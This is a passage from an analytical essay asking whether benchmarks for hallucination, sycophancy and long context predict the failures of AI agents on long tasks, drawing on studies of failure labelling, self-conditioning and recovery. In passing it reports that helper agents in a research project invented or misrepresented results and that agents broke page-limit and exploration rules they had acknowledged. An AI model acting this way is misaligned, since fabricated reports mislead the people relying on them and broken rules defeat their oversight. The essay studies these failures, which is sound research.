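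The reduction claim therefore has to pass a stricter test. Among equally capable models, each component should predict the matching kind of agent failure better than unrelated components do. A model's hallucination score should predict how often its agent invents a payment account, and its sycophancy score should predict how often the agent gives unjustified discounts. The table below illustrates this with invented correlations that control for general capability. All scores are error rates, so a positive correlation means that models that do worse on a component have more agent failures.

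| Benchmark | Invented facts | Unjustified discounts | Forgotten information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Long context | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The largest value in each column should belong to the matching benchmark. The values off the diagonal need not be zero, because some failures have more than one cause, as they did in the shops. If every value were close to zero, the benchmarks would add almost nothing to what general capability already predicts. If all three benchmarks predicted all three failures equally well, the likely explanation would be a shared cause that the capability measure did not capture.

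Researchers would need roughly 70 models to reliably tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.2, far more than the 6 to 14 in the studies whose model counts are known. They would also need to decide in advance which benchmark should match which failure, as Brown and colleagues did when they named the abilities before testing them. Searching through thousands of items, as PACE does, is good for forecasting but would almost always find something that matched.

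Above all, researchers would have to count each kind of failure separately, because all four studies predict how well an agent did, not how it failed. If a new model stopped inventing payment accounts but gave away more discounts, its overall score might not change, even if its hallucination and sycophancy scores had correctly predicted both changes.

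## Reading the failures, and removing their suspected causes

To count each kind of failure, someone has to read the records of the runs and decide what went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* describes a large attempt to do this with a benchmark called HORIZON. The researchers gave agents tasks involving websites, an operating system's command line, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. They lengthened the tasks by adding steps the agent could not skip, or by joining several tasks into one. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1,995 of the 3,132 runs failed.

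A language-model judge gave each failed run one of seven labels. The last column below adds whichever of the three component benchmarks is closest to each label.

| Label | What it covers | Closest component benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Wrong, missing or badly ordered steps, including single wrong actions | None |
| Environment | Changes that disrupt the task or that the agent misses, such as a pop-up | None |
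| Instruction | An unclear task, or a condition that the agent overlooks | None |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake that the agent repeats or builds on | None |
| False assumption | A guess that the agent treats as fact | Hallucination |
| Catastrophic forgetting | An earlier constraint that the agent ignores, often while it is still in the context | Long context |
| Memory limitation | Information that no longer fits in the context | Long context, in part |

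Planning error was the most common label in every domain and for both models.

| Failed runs | Planning error | Next most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 94.9% | all others together 5.1% |
| Databases | 79.3% | false assumption, 7.5% |
| Websites | 74.9% | environment, 11.3% |
| Command line | 36.7% | instruction, 25.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, all domains | 64.9% | memory limitation, 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all domains | 46.5% | environment, 32.5% |

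The paper's main conclusion is that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. This would be useful evidence, but readers cannot check the conclusion because the paper doesn't give the share of each type of failure at each task length. It does show that success falls steeply with length. With the robot arms, for example, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest tasks and 7.4% of the longest.

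The robot-arm failures also show that a test's design can determine how failures are labelled. The agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out. It could not observe or correct problems along the way, so almost any failure would look like a planning error.

The three labels that resemble hallucination or poor use of long context cover 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude's, or about 15% of the total. The paper's main text instead gives 27.5%, which is too high to be consistent with its breakdowns by domain and model. By either figure, most failures don't resemble hallucination, sycophancy or poor use of long context. No label corresponds to sycophancy, perhaps because most of these tasks involve no one for the agent to please.

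This is some evidence against the reduction claim, but a failure's label may describe a symptom instead of the cause. The paper gives the example of a planning failure that stems from a forgotten constraint. The shares also depend on which mistakes the researchers count. When Rahman and colleagues counted only the first mistake in each run, reasoning and planning accounted for 46% and wrong actions for 24%. When they counted every mistake, reasoning and planning fell to 35% and wrong actions rose to 45%.

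### How well the coders agreed

Two people labelling the same runs will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the coders agree on a share $p_o$ of the runs and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the HORIZON study, two experts who each labelled 40 failed runs had a kappa of 0.61. The automated judge and one human annotator had a kappa of 0.84, also on 40 runs. If chance would produce agreement on 40% of runs, these kappas mean that the two experts agreed on about 77% of runs, and the judge and the annotator on about 90%.

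The higher figure does not show that the judge is more accurate than a human expert. The judge may have matched one annotator's habits, including choices another expert would dispute. With only 40 runs, the 95% intervals are also wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the experts and 0.7 to 1 for the judge.

Forty runs are too few to show whether anyone can reliably identify the two kinds of failure that matter most here, false assumption and catastrophic forgetting. Together they account for only about 3% of all failures, so a typical set of 40 would include one or two.

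### Two research projects by AI agents

Reading fewer runs more closely can show more about causes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's version.

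The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes in the logs.

| Failure mode | Example | Closest component benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is publishable | Rejecting promising ideas after small tests on artificial data | None |
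| Uncreative responses to design flaws | Answering criticism with caveats and narrower claims | None |
| Ineffective backtracking | Never restarting the project after the early approaches failed | None |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finishing with over half of the model budget unspent | None |
| Instruction drift | Exceeding the page limit and ignoring rules about exploration | Long context, in part |

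Only instruction drift resembles one of the three weaknesses. The agents acknowledged the rules early and later broke them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to information degrading during compaction. A long-context benchmark would not directly measure that degradation. Lost information does not explain the unspent budget, because the agents could check their remaining money and time at any moment, and often did.

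Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times. This did little harm because the harness included instructions for the main agent to check their work, and the main agent caught the problem each time. A model that hallucinated less would have made fewer of these errors but would not necessarily have produced a better paper.

A component benchmark for judgement may be possible. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on forks, points in a long project where they must choose between directions. Models were less accurate when the consequences of the choice lay further ahead. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of the related GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. If scores on such questions predicted which agents abandon a bad approach in time, a broader version of the reduction claim would cover at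 least one of these failure modes.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and found nearly all the same failure modes. This makes it less likely that one faulty model or harness caused them. But the same team read the new logs after settling on five modes, and one of these was broad enough to include opposite behaviours. Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Both count as poor awareness of resources, but they may have different causes and would need different remedies.

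The team acknowledges that its results depend on interpretation. Its members disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or failed to revise their early beliefs. They say they may have noticed failures they expected more readily than others, and that some members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The task may also have contributed to the failures, since it required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had nothing worth publishing.

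### When a label fits everything

Labels broad enough to fit any failure provide no evidence for or against the reduction claim. HORIZON's "planning error" label includes single wrong actions, even a mistyped command, so an annotator could apply it to almost any failed run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* presents it as support for the scheme that every failure fitted one of its seven labels, but this result was close to guaranteed because the scheme has no label for failures that fit none of the seven.

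The labels also overlap. The paper uses "instruction" for an agent that fabricates a value for a missing field, but "false assumption" for one that enters a made-up name in a form. The phone number that an agent invented for Apple's review form could fit either label. Another agent gives in after repeated emotional pressure, which looks like sycophancy, but the paper labels it "history error accumulation". A supporter of the reduction claim could just as easily relabel many failures as hallucination or sycophancy.

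Blind coding would reduce this risk. The coders would not know which model produced a run, how that model scored on the component benchmarks or what the researchers hoped to find. They would use definitions fixed in advance, with examples of what does not count, and could answer "none of these" or "cannot tell".

The extra options can change the conclusion. Suppose that coders label 60 of 200 failures as hallucination when they must choose between hallucination, sycophancy and lost context, but only 20 when they can also choose "none of these". The other 40 were merely closer to hallucination than to the alternatives. If the coders hardly ever used the new option, that would support the reduction claim.

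Researchers could also mix in some runs where they caused the failure themselves, for example by deleting a supplier's address from the agent's notes. If the coders blame hallucination for the wrong address that follows, their other labels deserve less trust.

### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues removed two suspected causes of failure, poor planning and missing knowledge, by giving models the plan (which word to look up next) and the facts they needed (the list of numbers). The models still failed within a few turns. Models can therefore fail at a long task without poor planning or missing knowledge, although these may still cause most failures in realistic work.

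Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. The models looked up single numbers and added pairs of numbers nearly perfectly, even over many turns. When they were given each number and only had to add it to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It declined much more when they also had to look the number up. Good scores on isolated skills can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model combines them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews agent failures and finds a similar pattern in realistic tasks, where models that make single tool calls accurately often fail when a task needs several dependent ones.

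*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same family of models, measured several skills within the same runs. The model kept a written counter, which it increased by one at each step. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the processing of the current item. This suggests that tracking a changing state is a distinct weakness. It differs from hallucination and sycophancy, but a demanding long-context benchmark could include it, so the result fits a version of the reduction claim with better-chosen components.

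### Why earlier errors lead to more

When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the history, accuracy dropped. The task stayed the same, so harder tasks cannot explain the drop. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect after 100 turns when the history contained no errors, but not when it did. A long-context test with error-free input would therefore have missed this weakness.

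Models that reason at length may have escaped the effect because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, had trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they reason afresh at each turn. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped, which is consistent with the second explanation. Telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checking introduced errors and used up the context window.

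Deleting old turns worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed. Deleting a shop agent's old messages would also stop it from repeating some of its mistakes, but the agent would lose the record of what it had promised customers.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. But reasoning does not prevent agents from persisting with a failing approach. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reason at length, and neither started its research project over. They could have removed the influence of earlier failures by passing the question to a helper agent with an empty context, but the agents running on Opus 4.8 rarely did.

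Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic work by reading failed runs that another team had annotated. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store). These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers looked for repeated mistakes, which can have other causes. For example, an agent may repeat a useless search because it knows no better one.

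### Recovering from a mistake

Inserting faults can also show whether an agent recovers. *UndoBench* (2026) ran each task once normally and once with a fault, for 2,880 pairs of runs. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs but only 39.0% of the faulty ones. In pairs where the normal run succeeded, the faulty run also succeeded 46.7% of the time. Some of the failures in the rest of those pairs may be due to chance, because agents do not always solve the same task twice.

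Agents recovered in 42.8% of cases when they simply retried, and in 53.5% when they used a method based on idempotency, which means that repeating an action has no further effect (for example, a customer who is charged twice pays only once). Both methods had the same success rate in normal runs, so recovery can improve without any change in ordinary competence, and it depends partly on the harness. *The Horizon Gap* goes further and argues that the harness increasingly determines whether a system completes long tasks, partly because models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

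An agent's own mistakes may be harder to recover from than an inserted fault, because nothing signals that they have happened. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to measure how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, corrected its own errors on customer-service and tool-use tasks. The agent later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Larger models may well do better.

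Rahman and colleagues found that agents often notice a mistake but don't correct it. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never flagged it in its reasoning, but in 72.6% the agent kept acting without correcting it. So in at least a third of these runs, the agent noticed the mistake at some point but didn't correct it.

Agents do better when the environment makes errors obvious. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated world where agents gather food, build and fight, every agent that ran out of food eventually found some, and every builder whose site the simulator rejected eventually found a valid one. The agents had more trouble with details they had read much earlier, when no error message reminded them. Long-context benchmarks, which prompt the model to look for something, might miss this weakness.

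### Whether steps fail independently

These findings undermine the simple formula for success on long tasks, but less directly than they appear to. Let $a_i$ be the chance of getting step *i* right when every earlier step was right. The chance of completing *t* steps without an error is then

$$a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_t.$$

This product does not depend on what happens after an error. If a single error makes the task fail, self-conditioning cannot lower the success rate, because it begins only after the run has failed. The success rate falls faster than the formula predicts only if accuracy declines even when the history contains no errors. Sinha and colleagues found such a decline, but mostly in smaller models.

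*Beyond the Leaderboard* suggests that a "no-recovery bottleneck" makes success fall faster than it would with a constant error rate. As stated, this is mistaken, because the constant-error-rate formula already assumes that agents never recover, and any recovery would make success more likely than the formula predicts. A failure to recover only explains why small error rates are so damaging.

Self-conditioning matters when the first mistake doesn't ruin the run. In a vending business, one bad purchase costs some money, but the agent can still make good decisions afterwards. Its final balance depends heavily on whether the bad purchase leads to others. Neither accuracy on the first step nor a benchmark of separate questions measures this.

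A rough calculation suggests how much recovery could matter. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 69 steps without a mistake about half the time. If it also rescues 30.5% of the runs in which it makes one, as agents did in the study by Rahman and colleagues, it succeeds about 65% of the time. Either halving the error rate or doubling the share of runs it rescues would raise this to about 80%. Two models with identical scores on hallucination, sycophancy and long context could therefore differ substantially on long tasks if one recovered twice as often. That would support the separate-property claim for the usual benchmarks, although a short test with inserted faults might still predict the difference.
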